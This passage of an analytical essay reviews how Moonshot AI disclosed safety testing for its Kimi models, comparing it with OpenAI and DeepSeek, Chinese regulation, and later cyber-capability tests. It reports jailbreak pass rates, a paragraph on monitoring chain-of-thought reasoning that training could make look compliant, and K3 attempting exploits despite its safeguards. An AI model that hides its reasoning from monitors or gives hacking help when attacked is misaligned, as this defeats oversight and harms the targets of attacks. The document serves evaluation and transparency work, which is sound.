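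The American and British AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In the British tests, o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, behind the best comparison model at 46%. The institutes called their findings preliminary, and they tested what o1 could do, not whether it would refuse harmful requests. Still, the findings give outsiders some idea of how dangerous the model might be, and the k1.5 report has nothing comparable.

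R1 is the fairer comparison, because its paper is also a technical report on reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* covers safety training in a few sentences. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It judged helpfulness on the final answer alone but harmlessness on the whole response, including the chain of thought. This makes sense for a model whose reasoning users can read, since the reasoning could describe a dangerous procedure even if the model refuses to give it in the final answer.

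OpenAI had argued in a September post for leaving the chain of thought alone, because a developer can monitor a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation only if training hasn't taught the model to make that reasoning look compliant. (OpenAI's December method, which fine-tunes the model on chains of thought that refer to the safety rules, is slightly at odds with this.) The reinforcement learning reward for k1.5 took into account the length of the chain of thought but not its content. That might make k1.5's reasoning easier to monitor, by OpenAI's argument, but also more likely to contain something harmful, by DeepSeek's. Du and colleagues don't discuss the question.

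The first R1 paper includes no safety benchmark, so readers can't check whether the harmlessness reward worked. The only effect of safety training it measures is a lower score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7, below the 68.0 of DeepSeek's earlier V3, mainly because it declined to answer some of the questions after what the paper calls "safety RL". Without that training it could have scored above 70. The limitations the paper lists are weak function calling, a tendency to mix languages, sensitivity to the wording of prompts and modest progress in software engineering.

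### How far does the type of document excuse the gap?

It would be unfair to mark a technical report down for lacking the jailbreak tables of a system card. Publishing a technical report also works in Moonshot's favour, since Du and colleagues give the equations behind their training method and OpenAI's post on o1 contains none. If technical reports had to include safety tests, DeepSeek's first R1 paper would fail as well.

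The excuse is much weaker for leaving safety training out of the report. Du and colleagues set out to describe how Moonshot trained k1.5, from pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning, which would include any safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the subject can be covered briefly. A short paragraph on refusals would have been enough, or a sentence saying that Moonshot had tested the model and would publish the results elsewhere.

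k1.5 was also a product, but the project's GitHub page offered no safety document to go with the report. OpenAI could keep its September post brief because it had a system card to refer readers to. Moonshot may have tested k1.5 thoroughly in private or for Chinese regulators. But someone who read the whole report before using the chatbot could not have told whether Moonshot had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or was relying on filters around it.

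## Was this silence normal, and what has changed since?

Silence on safety like Moonshot's was common among AI developers in January 2025, though at least one Chinese competitor published a little more. Moonshot may have had safety results that only the government saw, because Chinese rules require developers to assess public chatbots for safety.

### What Moonshot had to tell the government

China regulates public chatbots under the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Ng, who works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise focused on AI safety, described the system in a late 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*. A developer must enter its model in a government algorithm registry and carry out a safety self-assessment as part of registering. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads most of this regulation. The developer does the testing and the government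 receives the results, but Ng mentions no duty to publish them.

For these assessments, developers largely followed a technical document that TC260, an official standards committee, issued in February 2024. It sorts safety risks into five main categories. According to Ng, regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security. TC260 also advised developers to watch closely for longer-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But it set no concrete tests for these risks, so a company could apparently meet every requirement without finding out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

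Kimi had been open to the public since October 2023, so Moonshot should have had a self-assessment on file by the time it launched k1.5. This is a good reason to think some safety testing of Kimi exists, but it is weaker evidence that k1.5 was tested, because an assessment made for the chatbot's launch would have examined an earlier model. Ng doesn't address whether a developer must repeat the assessment when it uses a new model in an existing service.

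The rules may also require less than an outsider would assume. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan. According to the summary, Chinese regulation of the most advanced models does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on companies reporting problems to the government promptly.

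Chinese companies can also have their models tested by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025, CAICT released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". None of the models came from Moonshot. CAICT anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI.

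CAICT found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often under attack, a 200% increase. k1.5 fits that description, but so do DeepSeek-R1 and many others. Because CAICT didn't name the model, the finding isn't evidence about k1.5 and can't help anyone choose between these models.

CAICT did name R1 in another test, which it ran with the financial technology company Ant Group. About 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. The same figure for k1.5 would be useful because Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not describe a reward for a harmless chain of thought.

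Chinese officials have paid more attention to the longer-term risks since then. The September 2026 briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a third version of TC260's AI safety framework and warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and about AI's use in biology.

### The commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, less than a month before k1.5 came out, 17 Chinese companies endorsed voluntary AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and support research on frontier risks. They also promised to increase transparency and make outside oversight possible.

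It is unclear whether Moonshot signed. Concordia AI names eight of the 17 signatories: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. Moonshot could be one of the other nine.

The answer probably matters less than it seems, because DeepSeek did sign and four weeks later published an R1 paper without a single safety benchmark. The transparency pledge evidently did not oblige a company to include safety tests in its next model report. CAICT followed up with the companies to compile best practices for the industry, asking for details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI considered this a sign of serious intent, and it may well have been, but the information was again going to an official body rather than to users.

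### How Moonshot's peers compared

Alibaba had published slightly more. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of openly released models, Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-2.5, which appeared weeks before k1.5, includes a brief safety evaluation. Alibaba found that the models rarely complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography or breaches of privacy. The study's researchers knew of no test by Alibaba of whether the models would still refuse after someone deliberately tried to remove their safeguards. They also concluded that public disclosures gave little sign of rigorous safety testing by the leading open-weight developers. Moonshot had not released k1.5's weights, so that criticism doesn't apply to k1.5 directly, but it does show that the usual standard was low.

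The standard was still low in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on their safety practices. Moonshot is not one of the nine. These are the grades for the three Chinese companies and, for comparison, the two Western companies with the lowest scores:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
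| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI (United States) | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | D- |

Poor disclosure is therefore not unique to Chinese companies. But none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, a document setting out which risks would lead a company to restrict or withhold a model. The Future of Life Institute attributed their grades largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

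All of this concerns Chinese or open-weight developers as a group. There is little commentary on k1.5's own documentation, and the launch coverage was mostly about its scores and its rivalry with OpenAI and DeepSeek. The index didn't assess Moonshot and was published 18 months after the k1.5 report, so its grades are not a judgment of either.

Moonshot's silence can reasonably be defended. The company was a startup less than two years old, publishing its first report on how it trained a model. It followed the custom of its field, and only a regulator was entitled to its safety results. Published safety documents are also an imperfect guide to conduct. The index's highest-ranked companies publish far more, yet the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger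 limits.

The defence does more to justify Moonshot's conduct than to meet its readers' needs. Even a thorough filing with the Cyberspace Administration could not help a school or business decide whether to rely on k1.5.

### The safety test in the Kimi K2 report

Moonshot published a safety evaluation six months after k1.5, in its July 2025 report on *Kimi K2*. The company used Promptfoo, a publicly available testing tool, to generate hostile prompts on 47 topics in five categories. It made three prompts for each combination of topic and attack method, and another three in Chinese where the tool supported the language. Human reviewers checked the results. Moonshot ran the same tests on three other open models. The pass rate is the share of cases a model handled safely.

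K2 did very well when the tool simply asked for something harmful. It passed at least 97% of such cases in every category but security, where it passed 78%. Results fell sharply under iterative jailbreaks, in which an automated attacker keeps trying:

| Pass rate under iterative jailbreak (%) | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 92.2 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
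| Crime | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Misinformation | 64.0 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 69.8 |
| Privacy | 76.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Security | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 78.0 |

In their discussion, Moonshot's researchers single out harmful content, where K2 was well ahead. K2 came last on privacy and tied for last on security. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the full table, which includes these weaker results.

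The pass rates are less precise than their decimal places make them look. The crime category has 11 topics, with three prompts per topic in each of two languages, which makes 66 prompts. That total fits the percentages exactly if K2 passed 38 and Qwen3 passed 35. With so few prompts, K2's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 70%, so its lead over Qwen3 could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the two DeepSeek models is large enough to take seriously. Some passes may not show that a model resisted an attack, because the researchers noticed that repeated rewriting could leave an attack prompt with little of its original meaning.

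The choice of comparison models is a bigger weakness. Moonshot compared K2 with Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemini and open models on coding and mathematics, but only with open Chinese models on safety. Readers can therefore see how far K2 trailed Claude in coding, but not how its refusals compared with Claude's.

The researchers also cautioned that some of the tests, which involve misuse of outside tools, suit AI agents better than a plain language model. This caveat is odd because the report is subtitled "Open Agentic Intelligence" and describes a model designed to use tools. The report's limitations section covers only performance problems, such as using too many tokens on hard tasks.

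Even so, K2's report was a clear improvement on k1.5's, and the evaluation takes up only about two pages.

### What outsiders have measured

Few if any safety tests of k1.5 have been published. Results for other Moonshot models can't replace them, because each model was trained differently and most have different safeguards. The later models have received much more outside attention, and their weights are public. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) records the release of K2.5's weights, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports the release of K3's.

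Some of the outside tests measured things Moonshot's K2 evaluation did not. Moonshot had checked whether K2 would respond safely to prompts about chemical and biological weapons, but a model that usually refuses may still be able to provide dangerous information if someone gets past the refusals. OpenAI tested for that capability in August 2025 while preparing to release its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology questions, and that Kimi K2 performed comparably. OpenAI's tests may therefore have provided the first public evidence of K2's potential for biological misuse.

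The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. K2 Thinking solved 40.0% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI also measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI is an agency of a rival government, and its choice of talking points is debatable, but the difference between languages is harder to dismiss because the same model produced all the answers. The difference also fits Ng's account of regulators who care first about social stability. Those regulators may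 examine this kind of behaviour most closely.

### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), left further details of training and evaluation for a later technical report. British and American testers published their results a week after launch, before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for releasing the weights.

*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that would take a human expert 32 steps and about 20 hours to break into. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June.

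| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 was therefore far behind the leaders but ahead of any earlier open-weight model. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would usually be harder to attack. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it initial access.

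The testers' finding about safeguards is more worrying than the scores. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure their full capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, so an ordinary user might get more hacking help from K3 than from a much more capable rival.

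Open weights also let outsiders test a model with and without the provider's filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compares K3 on Moonshot's service, where the filter is active, with the official weights on another company's servers, where there is no filter. Nobody outside Moonshot could have done this with k1.5. However, K3 reasoned at length only in the first set-up, so a difference in behaviour could come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

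Disclosure has not improved in every respect. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page notes that Moonshot's model card for K3 does not name the pretraining datasets or explain how the company collected and labelled the data. The k1.5 report gave more detail about its data.

### Holding back a capability

Moonshot went further when it introduced its next model, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026. It announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming skills. This makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because users can remove a filter more easily than they can add missing knowledge.

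According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The failure rate was twice as high with the restrictions, at 19% compared with 9.5%. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the restrictions slowed the growth of Moonshot's hacking capability without reversing it. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't rerun it. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode on open models and safety, has a segment on the "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks".

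Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. This is a real commitment, and the k1.5 report contains nothing like it, but it still permits a lot. A model that only equalled the best closed system would satisfy it, even though Moonshot could not recall the weights after release. K3 would have met this standard easily by the British and American measurements.
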